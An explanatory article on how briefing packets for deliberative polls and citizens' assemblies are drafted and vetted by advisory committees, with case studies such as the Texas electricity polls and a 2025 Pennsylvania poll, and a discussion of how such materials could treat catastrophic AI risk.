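# Stakeholder-vetted briefing materials for deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, and their use on catastrophic AI risk

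## Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and the texts they give participants

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to roughly mirror a wider population, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and then give their judgement. Governments convene most of the well-known ones, and universities and civic groups run others, on subjects from voting systems to hospital sites and nuclear power. Because the members are not experts, the organiser usually sends them a briefing packet with written background on the issue, the main options and the arguments for and against each. On a contentious subject, the organiser often asks an advisory committee of opposing interests to check the packet before the members read it.

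*Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019), a statement by twelve academic specialists, defines a mini-public by two features. Members reach their conclusions only after receiving information and discussing it openly, and they form, as far as possible, a representative subset of the population. Selection by lottery distinguishes a mini-public from a town hall meeting, where the people who care most turn up. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote of a "minipopulus" in 1970, according to *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025). By 1989 Dahl had in mind perhaps a thousand citizens deliberating for perhaps a year on a single issue, advised by a committee of scholars.

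In practice, these exercises have been smaller and much more common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 by public authorities in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Of the 148 most recent, 41% dealt with the environment. In Germany, 58 mini-publics began or finished in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) by a German website on citizens' assemblies.

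### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, first proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods. The proposal grew out of a complaint about ordinary polls. *Virtual Democratic Possibilities* (Fishkin, 2000) explains the complaint using "rational ignorance", a phrase from the economist Anthony Downs. A citizen with one vote among millions knows that the vote will hardly affect the result, and so has little reason to study the candidates or the arguments, and plenty of other things to do. Ordinary polls therefore give a fair count of opinions that many respondents have barely thought about.

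George Gallup, the pioneer of scientific polling, hoped in the 1930s that newspapers, radio and polls would together recreate the New England town meeting for a whole nation. Fishkin argues that hardly anyone pays attention in a meeting that large. A deliberative poll brings together a smaller group, chosen by random sample as in an ordinary poll so that every citizen has an equal chance of a place. It gives participants the time, materials and discussion partners that people lack in daily life. Organisers also pay them, typically between 75 and 200 dollars a day according to Participedia, partly so that poorer people come.

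Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set out the sequence:

1. Researchers draw a random sample and interview its members about the issue.
2. They invite the people they have interviewed to an event, usually a weekend long, and send the briefing packet to those who accept.
3. At the event participants alternate between small groups and full sessions. The organisers assign people to the groups at random, and a trained moderator leads each one. In the full sessions, panels of experts and policymakers with differing views answer questions that the groups have written.
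4. Participants answer the original questions again, in a confidential questionnaire, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Nobody asks the participants for a verdict or a consensus. Many polls have a control group, a separate random sample whose members answer the questions without deliberating, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of the event from the effect of the news.

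The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people spent a weekend discussing crime, as described in Stanford University's *The first Deliberative Polling®*. Terry Kirby reported in the *Independent*, which ran the poll with the broadcaster Channel 4, that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. More than 150 polls have followed in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Fishkin holds the trademark and, according to the same page, has directed or advised all of these polls. Much of the published evidence on the method thus comes from its inventor and his collaborators.

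### The citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly takes far longer than a deliberative poll and ends in a document. British Columbia held the first in 2004, on how the province should elect its legislature, a question in which party politicians had an obvious interest. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD report with data up to 2019, Česnulaitytė found six exercises that met her definition of a citizens' assembly. They averaged 90 members and about 19 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. The government-commissioned deliberative polls in the same data averaged 226 participants and 1.6 days.

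Recruitment for assemblies and similar panels now often runs in two stages. The organiser posts invitations to a random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters, and then draws members by lot from those who accept, in proportions that match the population on traits such as age and sex. Members first learn about the issue by hearing and questioning experts, interest groups and people it affects. They may also take submissions from the wider public. Then they weigh the options, draft recommendations with the help of facilitators, and vote. The report goes to the government, often with a minority report, and the government replies. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion among other subjects, and its recommendation on abortion led the government to call a referendum.

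Written material plays a somewhat different role in the two formats. Assembly members can ask for more information or another witness, and the organiser has time between weekends to find them. There are also months in which someone can notice a mistake in an early paper. Participants in a weekend poll can question the panels, but most of their preparation comes from one packet, and they hand in their answers two days after they arrive.

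Scholars disagree about which format deserves more trust. Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public should go beyond surveying its members and produce a recommendation with reasons. Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, objects to jury-style bodies because the search for a common verdict presses people to go along with the crowd, and because about 25 members are too few to test whether the group resembled the public at the outset or whether its changes of opinion were more than chance. Spada and Peixoto object to the small size of mini-publics in general. The median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60% of a population favours a policy, support in random groups of 40 will mostly fall between 45% and 75%, even before deliberation.

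The case for listening to a mini-public rests partly on the claim that its members had a fair chance to learn. Briefing materials matter a great deal to that claim, though better ones cannot make up for a small sample.

### What the packet is for

Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion, and give five criteria for it. The table lists each criterion with what a briefing packet can contribute to it.

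| Criterion | What it requires | The packet's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Participants back their arguments with appropriate and reasonably accurate factual claims | Large: it gives everyone the same checked facts |
| Balanced | Arguments meet contrary arguments | Large: it sets out the case for and against each proposal |
| Conscientious | Participants talk and listen with civility and respect | Almost none: this is the moderators' work |
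| Substantive | Participants judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them and however well they speak | Small: this depends mostly on the participants |
| Comprehensive | Every view that a significant part of the population holds gets attention | Large: a view missing from the packet may never come up |

The packet also serves as an agenda for discussion, because Fishkin and Luskin make moderators responsible for ensuring that each group airs all the major proposals and arguments in it. An argument the drafters omit will come up only if a participant or panellist happens to think of it.

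Advisory committees usually check for accuracy and balance, but the criteria leave some room for dispute about both. Balance requires that arguments get an answer, but this doesn't settle whether a claim with little evidence deserves as much space as a claim with a great deal. Comprehensiveness depends on how many people hold a view, yet Fishkin and Luskin describe packets as covering the proposals prominent in debate among elites. A packet could therefore omit a popular opinion that no politician or expert defends. It could also omit a warning that only a few specialists give, even a sound one, because too few people hold that view to earn it space.

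Accuracy is less simple than it looks because the arguments contain both plain facts and empirical premises, a distinction drawn by Fishkin and Luskin. Empirical premises are debatable claims about how the world works, on which an argument depends. For example, it is a fact that the United States spends less than 1% of its budget on foreign aid, but the claim that more aid would make the country safer is an empirical premise. A committee can fairly ask only that the packet present such a premise as somebody's contention and give the reply.

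Even plain facts can have a large effect on participants' opinions. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) reports on a deliberative poll of 343 Americans in Philadelphia in January 2003. The share who knew roughly how little of the budget went to foreign aid rose from 19% to 64%, and support for increasing aid rose from 20% to 53%. Brady and colleagues attribute the rise in support to the rise in knowledge. Comparing answers before and after cannot separate the effect of one figure from that of everything else participants heard that weekend, but the explanation is plausible, and a wrong figure might have changed their views just as much.

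### Why outsiders check it

The organiser decides what participants learn first. It invites them because they resemble a public that has not studied the issue, so they are badly placed to notice a slanted figure or a missing option. The event's sponsor may have a preferred answer, and even an organiser with no stake in the outcome can mistake a familiar framing for a neutral one.

Brady and colleagues accept that results depend partly on the briefing materials and the choice of experts, and call the issue fundamental. They respond that the Philadelphia organisers prepared the packet in consultation with academics and with former officials of both Democratic and Republican administrations, and opened all of it to the press. These are reasonable safeguards, but they do not show how much the packet affected the results. Two years later, Fishkin and Luskin still listed the effect of briefing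 materials among their unanswered questions.

Specialists differ on how firmly to require outside review. Fishkin includes a balanced advisory board among the conditions for a sound exercise, and Farrell and colleagues say that vetting experts and briefing packets is essential on contentious matters. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, another chapter of the OECD report, Chwalisz asks organisers to publish all the materials, disclose the funding and stay at arm's length from the commissioning authority, but she asks for a board of differing viewpoints only "depending on the context". In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of around twenty citizens assesses an upcoming ballot measure. Česnulaitytė reports that, because of political pressures, the organisers write no packet in advance, and the citizens take evidence directly from the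 rival campaigns and independent experts.

Political pressure is the other reason for outside review. People who expect to lose can attack the text before there is a result. Karpowitz and Raphael (2014), in *Introduction to Deliberation, democracy, and civic forums*, describe such an attack on "Our Budget, Our Economy", a set of forums on the US federal deficit that the organisation AmericaSpeaks held in June 2010. More than 3,000 people took part in 19 communities. They had applied or answered targeted recruitment, so this was not a mini-public in the strict sense. Thirty budget experts of varied ideology had worked on the briefing materials, but before the forums opened, bloggers and advocates denounced the materials as a device for cutting Social Security, the public pension system. Two respected political scientists, Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs, warned that one sponsor, the economically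 conservative Peter G. Peterson Foundation, might shape the text and the agenda to serve its own aims.

Contrary to the critics' fears, participants overwhelmingly preferred to shore up Social Security by taxing high earners more, and over half of the groups declined to cut the deficit by as much as the organisers had asked. 73% of participants agreed that the meeting was fair and unbiased. Karpowitz and Raphael, who want such forums to succeed, still judge that the attacks had undercut its legitimacy before it began. A varied panel of experts had not been enough to protect it. Organisers who bring in stakeholders hope that an interest group will find it hard to call a packet rigged once its own representative has approved it.

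### When the parties dispute the danger

That hope is most plausible when people disagree about what to do. Fishkin thinks public deliberation is properly about such questions, with experts supplying evidence about likely effects and the public deciding which goals justify the trade-offs. He accepts that some facts may also be disputed and that some risks cannot be measured. For example, he notes that scientists know enough to worry about what climate change may do to the Gulf Stream, but cannot say how likely or how large the effect would be. He thinks people can still weigh the trade-offs in such cases. However, he gives no rule for how briefing materials should describe a risk when advisory board members disagree about whether it is serious.

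That problem is acute for catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term covers both deliberate misuse and systems that act against their makers' intentions, but excludes lesser harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Some specialists consider the danger grave, while others consider it speculative or a distraction from harms already under way.

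Opponents in an ordinary policy dispute, such as one over a new road, can often agree on the background facts and disagree only about the arguments. In disputes over catastrophic AI risk, they also disagree about the background, including how likely a catastrophe is, an empirical question on which most of the case for or against any strict AI policy depends. Some committee members would have reason to reject briefing materials that describe the danger as established, and others would have reason to reject materials that describe it as conjecture. Giving both views equal space can create false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally well supported when they are not, and the two camps would disagree about which side it favours. Organisers developed stakeholder vetting for disputes over policy, and it is an open question whether a committee that is also divided over the reality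 of the danger can approve materials that still tell participants anything useful.

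## How a briefing packet is written

Drafting a packet takes months, and early choices limit what reviewers can change later. *Participatory Methods Toolkit* (Elliott, 2005), a practitioner's manual from two Belgian institutions, gives a six-month schedule for a deliberative poll. In the first two months, the organisers read the literature, begin to frame the issue and ask the advisory committee and stakeholders how they see it. In the third month, they write a draft, test it on ordinary readers and compose the survey questions. The committee reviews the draft in the fourth month, while a polling firm runs the first survey. The packet is then printed, and participants should have it at least a week before they meet.

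Stanford University and Helena, a nonprofit, have run a series of deliberative polls called America in One Room since 2019. They organised the June 2025 poll in Pennsylvania in only two months, according to *175 Pennsylvanians meet in Philadelphia with goal to guide state policy* (2025), a report by WITF, a public radio station in the state capital. Journalists found several factual errors in the poll's 60-page briefing packet, and the organisers then explained in some detail how they had written it.

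### Naming the issue

Elliott warns that how organisers frame an issue often determines how people discuss it. She wants readers to recognise their own values in the text and see the drawbacks of each course of action.

The framing also determines what is not up for discussion. *Climate and Energy* (2021), the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's packet for an online America in One Room poll, is framed around how the United States should confront its climate problems. The introduction reports that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures. The packet's reference point is "net zero", at which humans remove as much greenhouse gas from the air each year as they add. The packet thus takes the danger as given, and participants argue about energy sources, taxes and timetables.

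The scientific consensus gave the drafters good grounds for that choice. Organisers of a poll on catastrophic AI risk would face the same choice with much less agreement. They could ask "How should governments reduce the danger?", which takes the danger as given, or "How serious is the danger?", which opens it to debate.

### Choosing the options

For each course of action, Elliott asks for a short description, an explanation of what it would mean for the communities, governments and industries affected, and a list of pros and cons in everyday language. She advises organisers to offer at least three options because, she says, having only two makes the discussion more polarised. She cites no evidence for this, though it is plausible. Her own example, on air pollution, has only two options (strict standards for industry, or voluntary changes of habit), and the published manual still contains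 an editor's note below them asking for a third.

The America in One Room packets mostly use a different format, listing many separate proposals with arguments for and against each, and participants rate each one. This gives precise survey results but lets people avoid some trade-offs. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports that in Pennsylvania, support for defending Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, while support for raising defence spending by 5% a year fell from 44% to 29%. A person can consistently hold both views, for example by thinking the present budget is sufficient, but the format did not require anyone to reconcile them.

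The energy guide from National Issues Forums (2014), a US network of discussion forums, instead groups actions into a few broad strategies and sets out the drawbacks of each action. Participants then have to choose between whole strategies, which may feel artificial to someone who likes half of one and half of another.

In either format, the drafters must decide how to treat the option of changing nothing. If a packet lists only reforms, the case for the present arrangement appears only in the arguments against each reform. The University of Houston's *Immigration policy options* deals with this by including current laws among its options, with arguments for and against them too.

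A proposal can also be too vague to argue about. Among Pennsylvania participants, support for the goal of making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so rose from 83% to 96%. The statement includes no specific measure or cost, so it is hard to say what arguments anyone would list against it.

### Two tests for what gets in

Fishkin and Luskin select proposals by their prominence among elites and points of view by how many people hold them, and the two tests can give different results. The Pennsylvania agenda included ranked-choice voting, in which voters number the candidates in order of preference. It passes the first test because it has well-known advocates in politics. It might well have failed the second, since most participants seemed unfamiliar with it and support for using it in local elections reached only 37%.

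The first test is easier to apply, since organisers can read bills and manifestos, but the result depends on whose bills they read. Many of the Pennsylvania election proposals matched a bill sponsored by Joanna McClinton, the Democratic speaker of the state House. A Helena representative said that the researchers had worked with McClinton's office on the discussion prompts, according to Votebeat's *Support for early voting, voter ID grows among Pennsylvanians* (2025). McClinton answered participants' questions at the event and afterwards welcomed the growing support for key parts of her bill. The list wasn't one-sided, since it included a strict photo identification rule that began as a Republican position and that a majority of Democrats came to support. Still, the choice of questions gave a politician a way to influence the exercise without changing the arguments. Helena's chief executive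 told WITF that neither Helena nor the funder had editorial control, but that assurance doesn't cover McClinton's office.

To apply the second test, organisers need evidence about public opinion before drafting begins. For the first America in One Room, in 2019, the organisers took their five subjects from polling on what mattered most in the coming presidential election, according to Helena's *America in One Room* page. Polls work well for choosing subjects but less well for finding detailed proposals, which few people have in mind. It therefore makes sense to let the public choose the subjects and to take the proposals from people who work on them.

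Neither test sets a standard of evidence for a view, and Fishkin and Luskin give no figure for a "significant" portion. Elliott instead asks stakeholders from various sides to help identify the options. A small group could get an unusual warning into the packet this way, if the organiser thinks to invite the group.

### Facts and empirical premises

Most arguments in a packet mix facts, empirical premises and value judgements. One Pennsylvania proposal would have limited yearly rent increases to 5% plus local inflation, with a maximum of 10%. Participants weighed protecting current renters against rent control's effect on the housing supply. What the law now allows is a fact that anyone can look up. Whether a cap would lead to fewer homes in the long run is an empirical premise. It has a true answer, and economists can gather evidence about it, but informed people may still disagree. How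 much a current tenant's security should count against a future tenant's chance of finding a home is a value judgement, which evidence cannot settle.

Fishkin and Luskin treat the difference between facts and premises as a matter of degree. They call empirical premises "relatively debatable" and contrast them with "more purely factual information". A claim can therefore move from one category to the other as evidence accumulates. For example, scientists and the public argued for decades about whether rising greenhouse gas levels would harm people, but the 2021 climate packet presents the harm as established.

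Drafters can state a fact in their own voice with a source that reviewers can check, but they have to attribute a premise to whoever holds it and include a reply. A reviewer who rejects the premise may still accept that the packet reports it fairly, so opponents can approve the same text without agreeing with each other. This only works if they agree on which statements are premises.

The survey also treats facts and premises differently. It tests facts with knowledge questions that have right answers. In the deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, for example, the share of participants who knew the terms on which a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. The survey presents premises as statements to agree or disagree with, so researchers can test whether people's policy views follow from their premises and values. Fishkin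 and Luskin report that this connection is generally stronger after deliberation.

Checking each fact does not ensure that a packet is balanced, because a true fact can favour one side. In the Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro, some facts favoured the "yes" camp and others the "no" camp, so a packet containing only the facts that favoured "yes" would have been accurate but slanted.

Attributing an argument to its supporters doesn't excuse a false premise either. The Pennsylvania packet covered "pre-canvassing", the processing of postal ballots before election day. Votebeat's *How would ordinary voters resolve Pennsylvania's big election policy debates?* (2025) identified two errors in that section. The drafters wrote that the state already allowed pre-canvassing, which state law forbids. They also listed possible delays to results as an argument against the proposal, but election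 officials say that pre-canvassing would speed up results.

A reviewer who checked only the factual background could easily have missed the second error, because it looked like one side's opinion. Reviewers should also ask whether any informed opponent makes the argument, and on what evidence. In this case the organisers excluded the data on the proposal from their results.

Even experienced organisers can confuse the categories. The Pennsylvania summary uses the term "empirical premise" for the statement that vacant or underused properties are a missed opportunity for addressing pressing housing needs. After deliberation, 80% of participants agreed with it. The number of vacant properties is a fact, and whether converting them would lower rents is an empirical premise. But "missed opportunity" and "pressing" are judgements about what ought to happen, so the 80% figure doesn't show what participants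 believed about the housing market.

### A page from the 2021 climate packet

Page 8 of the climate packet, which summarises the third of four discussion sessions, illustrates these distinctions. It describes four "pathways" to net zero by 2050. Renewables Only relies on sources such as sun, wind, water and geothermal heat. Nuclear Complement adds new nuclear plants. Mixed Technology also keeps some fossil fuels and offsets their emissions by capturing carbon. The last pathway, labelled both "High Biofuels" and "Heavy Biofuels", also shifts a significant amount of land from food crops to energy crops.

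| Statement on the page | How the drafters present it | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| The United States emits 13% of the world's greenhouse gases and China 30% | In their own voice | Fact |
| The new generation of nuclear plants is safer | In their own voice, within the description of an option | Empirical premise |
| Renewables Only has the highest potential for job growth | As an argument by its proponents | Empirical premise |
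| Renewables Only would require four times the present electricity supply by 2050 | As part of an argument by its critics | Empirical premise, since it is a projection |
| Growing energy crops in place of food may raise food prices | In their own voice, with "may" | Empirical premise |
| Carbon capture is just an excuse to keep using fossil fuels | As something "some say" | Mostly a judgement about motives |

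Much of the page is careful. The drafters note that emissions per person are substantially higher in the United States than in China or India. Without that comparison, the other emissions figures and the drafters' phrase "only 13%" could suggest that American action hardly matters. The page offers four pathways, which follows Elliott's advice to offer more than two, and it gives at least one objection to each.

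The weaker points are small and easy to miss. The definition of the nuclear option includes the word "safer", so an opponent of nuclear power has no natural place to answer it. The drafters first attribute the projection about electricity to critics, but in the next sentence they write in their own voice that the other pathways need only about half as large an increase. They introduce one objection with "some point out", which implies that it is true, and another with "some say", which doesn't. The page gives no sources for its figures, although the summary of the first session does. All four pathways reach net zero, so a reader who rejects that goal has none to choose, even though the introduction presents the goal itself as a question for participants.

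Experts with different perspectives vetted the packet, and the full arguments come later in it, so none of this amounts to propaganda. But the cover letter advises participants to read the summaries first and not to worry if they never finish the rest. Some of them may have read little on the subject beyond a page like this, so a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the summaries.

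### How much to leave out

The climate packet has about 17 pages of background for its four sessions and 21 pages of proposals with arguments for and against, plus an introduction, summaries and a glossary. Other packets have been much shorter. Matthews (2007), in *Did the deliberation deliver?*, criticised the one for Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll on the future of the European Union. That packet had 25 lightly printed pages on subjects ranging from the welfare state to the admission of new members, with three points in favour and three against for each policy area.

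Matthews accepted that the arguments were fairly balanced. Politicians from the Eurosceptic Jens-Peter Bonde to the pro-European Andrew Duff had scrutinised the text. But he complained that it gave readers hardly any statistics and didn't tell them what current EU policy was or which countries took which position. He also objected to a pie chart of the EU budget that made farm spending, the largest single item, appear second largest by combining five other areas, including research, energy and regional aid, into one bigger slice. He compared the exercise to a trial in which someone had withheld evidence from the jury. In the last session, after a weekend of discussion, one group asked the panel what role the European Parliament plays within the EU.

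That question is weaker evidence than it looks. The group may have wanted to hear politicians describe their own job, or may not have read the packet, in which case a longer one wouldn't have helped. Matthews was also writing before the results came out, so he couldn't know what participants had learned. His other points are harder to dismiss, because redrawing the chart would have taken no extra space and stating current policy would have taken only a few lines per subject.

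The Pennsylvania packet was more than twice as long and had a similar gap. A spokesperson told Votebeat that the drafters had left out the two audits the state already requires after each election to avoid overwhelming participants. Facts about current practice can matter a good deal to a discussion. Votebeat's reporter watched a group consider whether the state should add 11 days of early voting. The group mostly discussed whether this would duplicate postal voting. They did not take into account that Pennsylvanians can already request, complete and return a postal ballot in one visit to an election office, an option that has caused long queues and confusion.

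A packet has to be short enough that participants will read it. But these cases suggest that a description of the present situation should be among the last things cut, because it is short, mostly factual and relevant to every proposal for change. Cutting a third or fourth argument on the same side is usually a smaller loss.

### Testing the text and fixing the survey

Elliott recommends writing at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) and using large print, pictures and charts. She also suggests a video version for people who struggle with text. Organisers should test the draft on a focus group at least once, and preferably several times.

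This testing is meant, in her words, to make the alternatives "equally credible, as choices, to proponents of all sides". Ordinary readers can report that a passage is confusing, or that they can guess which option the writer prefers. They are less able to judge whether committed supporters of an option would recognise their own case in it, so the organisers need to ask those supporters too. Few lay readers will notice a missing argument, though some do catch mistakes. One Pennsylvania participant, a teacher, told WITF that she had spotted a few of the errors. She thought they had done no harm, because her group discussed the ideas behind each law rather than whether it was already in force.

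"Equally credible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a reasonable person could choose any of the options, which is a good standard for disputes over values. For example, a tax and a regulation can both be reasonable answers to air pollution. But if it means that the premises behind each option should look equally well supported, drafters would have to hide differences in the evidence, which is false balance. Elliott's phrase "as choices" favours the first reading. That reading is harder to apply when the options depend on different beliefs about a danger, because someone who thinks a grave threat is imaginary won't see an option for dealing with it as sensible.

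The survey has to cover the same proposals as the packet, so that participants answer questions about proposals whose pros and cons they have read. The climate packet's cover letter tells participants that the packet's boxes cover the issues in the survey. In Elliott's schedule, the first survey goes out in the fourth month and the organisers finish the packet in the fifth. After people have answered the first survey, reviewers can still correct a fact or add an argument, but nobody can reword a proposal without spoiling the comparison between the two sets of answers. Anyone who thinks an option is missing or has loaded wording therefore has to object before the first survey begins.

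### Drafting with language models

Organisers have begun to use large language models for parts of this work. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit called Policy Synth, from the GovLab and the Citizens Foundation. Its AI agents research a topic on the web at large scale, and the findings become the basis for briefs that introduce the topic to participants. Goldberg and colleagues also suggest storing material from experts in a database, so that participants can ask a model questions and get answers that cite the experts' text. The packet could then stay short, since it would not have to anticipate every question. They warn that models sometimes invent information and have difficulty representing the opinions of minority groups, and they propose an independent body to review machine-written text before publication.

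Some evidence on slant comes from a related task. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss experiments at Google DeepMind with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system works in several steps:

1. Members of a small group each write a paragraph of opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
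2. One model drafts many candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the round of criticism tended to give minority views too much weight.

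Whether that is a flaw depends on whether balance means equal or proportionate space. It does suggest a risk for packets, which also go through rounds of comments. A model that revises a draft to satisfy its critics may concede the most to the reviewers who object most. But the experiments tested a narrower task than packet drafting. The system summarised opinions that participants had just written, and the main measure was whether they endorsed the summary. A model that writes background facts from its own research might have quite different biases, and readers can endorse a false statement.

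The Pennsylvania poll's organisers told WITF that errors entered the briefing packet during AI editing. Research assistants had written the packet, partly from earlier material, and a committee of experts had reviewed it. The organisers then used AI to help deal with the committee's suggestions and to simplify the language to an eighth-grade level. In many of the election sections, an automated detector classified between 80% and 100% of the text as AI-generated. This is consistent with the organisers' account, because a detector would probably flag human writing that a model had thoroughly reworded. Fishkin apologised for the errors and promised to review the process, but maintained that the packet as a whole was reliable.

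The Pennsylvania committee reviewed one version, and participants received another. Models have improved a good deal since the spring of 2025, and a current one might not reverse the argument about pre-canvassing, but a careless human editor could also have caused such a mismatch. Organisers can prevent this by simplifying the text first and sending the committee exactly what participants will read.

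## Who sits on the advisory committee

The Pennsylvania organisers sent their draft to a committee of experts. In other polls the reviewers have been lobbyists, campaigners and company staff who wanted participants to reach opposing conclusions. Practitioners recommend both kinds of committee, and the choice affects which mistakes reviewers are likely to catch.

### Opposing stakeholders and neutral experts

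Fishkin and Luskin describe the reviewers in the usual deliberative poll as "issue stakeholders", people or organisations with something to gain or lose from the decision. In Fishkin (2018), the committee's members, who hold different points of view, put together the agenda and create the briefing materials themselves rather than only checking a draft.

Elliott recommends a group of "credible subject matter experts (neutral if they exist)". She also wants the members to represent a balance of perspectives, which would be unnecessary if they were all neutral. Her committee is therefore closer to a group of specialists who disagree with each other but don't speak for any organisation. The organisers print the members' names in the packet, so the members vouch for it personally.

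GPSJ, a British public-sector magazine, describes a similar division between experts and stakeholders in the UK's government-backed science dialogues. Experts provide technical input from fields that include philosophy and social science as well as physics and biology. Stakeholders present views and evidence from a particular standpoint, often for a lobby or special interest group.

Suppose a packet on electricity supply includes a page on wind power. An engineer can check whether the cost per unit is right and whether good evidence supports the claim about reliability. A wind developer can check whether the page gives the best argument for wind, and a gas company can do the same for the case against. Both companies have a strong motive to read every line, which a busy professor may lack.

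Each kind of reviewer also has blind spots. Specialists may share an assumption that is standard in their field but controversial outside it, and they may not know which argument an opponent would most want to make. Stakeholders may overlook an error that doesn't hurt anyone's case, and they may be willing to omit something that would embarrass all of them. Nobody on the committee represents people who have no organisation.

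One person can be both an expert and a stakeholder, such as a scientist whose field a proposed law would restrict. If an organiser seats that scientist as a neutral expert without also seating a critic of the research, the organiser has in effect given one side a seat.

### The Texas electricity polls

The best-documented stakeholder committees are those that eight electric utilities in and around Texas set up between 1996 and 1998. The utilities were regulated monopolies that had to give the state's Public Utility Commission their plans for meeting future demand, and the commission required them to consult their customers first. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission wanted them to consult scientific samples of the public who had had a chance to become informed.

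Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, explain why older methods of consulting the public had fallen short. Focus groups were small and taught people little, while open meetings attracted mainly representatives of interests with a lot at stake, who were very well informed but highly untypical of the public. In the deliberative polls, these representatives sat on the advisory committee and the expert panels, while the opinions came from around 200 randomly selected customers.

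Subsidiaries of Central and South West, a Dallas utility company, ran the first three polls. Jones (1997), a member of the company's communications staff, reports in *Educated Opinions* that Fishkin agreed to take part because all the stakeholder groups could help prepare the survey and briefing materials and could speak on the panels. The company drew the committee from the groups that normally intervened in cases before the commission, including environmental groups, consumer advocates and potential competitors. Luskin and colleagues, describing all eight polls, also list shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users.

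*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that the committees approved the participants' materials, the questionnaire, the expert panels and the overall organisation of each event. The first poll took three months to prepare and the next two took two months each. For those polls the packet was a 16-page tabloid newspaper, with a 17-minute video, that compared four options: saving energy, buying power from elsewhere, building fossil fuel plants and building renewable ones. The organisers needed several rewrites to give a fair picture of every side, according to the research psychologist who worked on the events.

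Luskin and colleagues report that every committee produced a document that all its members could agree was fair and balanced. Lehr and colleagues say that the materials only had to be balanced and that the committees did not have to reach consensus. Both accounts can be true if, as Jones describes, the members agreed that the text reported each view fairly but still disagreed about the views. The difference affects who can block a text, which the next section covers.

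On the environment, the newspaper told readers that burning fossil fuels causes emissions, and that some people wanted to reduce these at all costs while others worried about the rising price of environmental controls. An oil company and an environmental group could both accept that passage because it did not require them to agree on how much harm the emissions did. In the several surveys that asked about global warming, between 69% and 75% of customers called it serious or somewhat serious beforehand, and the answers hardly changed. The parties were mainly arguing about what to build, and the committee could leave largely unsettled how serious the danger was.

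Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay more for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans, and more than 1,000 megawatts of new capacity followed. Lehr and colleagues credit good sites and better technology as well as the polls. They also report that nobody seriously questioned the legitimacy of the process. Two of the four authors, William Guild and Dennis Thomas, had an interest in that conclusion because they had worked on the polls, and Thomas had first suggested the method to the company. But critics of the utilities could easily have complained to the regulator, so a serious dispute would have been hard to hide.

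However, none of the published committee lists mentions people who would live beside a new plant or power line, though the lists may be incomplete. Even a group with a seat on the committee may not get its subject discussed. Potential competitors helped review the materials for the first three polls, but those materials barely mentioned opening the electricity market to competition, which was not yet a major issue in Texas politics. Participants' support for deregulation nevertheless appeared to fall. In the five later polls, which covered the subject directly, support sometimes rose and sometimes fell, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. Committee members can check what is on the agenda, but they may not foresee which omission will matter a year later.

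### Who appoints the members

In Elliott's scheme, the sponsor, who usually has a stake in the issue, picks a respected non-partisan body to convene the poll, and that body's project team recruits the advisory committee. The sponsor sits on a separate steering group with decision-makers, stakeholders and the polling firm. This group guides the process and keeps the important people informed. Elliott also advises finding sponsors on all sides of the issue.

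This keeps the sponsor's staff off the committee that judges the text. The sponsor still has some influence, because it chose the body that chose the members. One of the steering group's purposes is to make sure the sponsor supports the materials, so the sponsor can also object to passages it dislikes.

Texas took the opposite approach. The utilities paid for the polls and sat on the committees with the groups that opposed them before the regulator. Those groups, and some of the regulator's staff who were also members, guarded against the utilities' influence. Vermont used a similar arrangement in 2007, with a state department as the sponsor instead of a utility. Raab and Sedano (2008) describe a diverse panel of stakeholders that helped the department and its consultants prepare background documents and more than 100 polling questions. The department used these in public workshops and in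 a deliberative poll of about 150 residents on where the state should get its electricity. Keeping the sponsor off the committee is the better protection when its opponents are weak or badly organised, but when they are strong, it may be safer to have the sponsor argue its case in front of them than to let it exert influence from elsewhere.

British practice relies more on experts. Sciencewise, a public programme, supports dialogues in which members of the public discuss science policy with specialists. It offers projects a dedicated adviser and up to 50% of their funding (Government Science and Engineering, *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making*, 2026). The 2018 principles for these projects, set out in Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, call for "relevant stakeholders" to be involved in oversight, including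 the production of materials, but let the organiser decide who is relevant.

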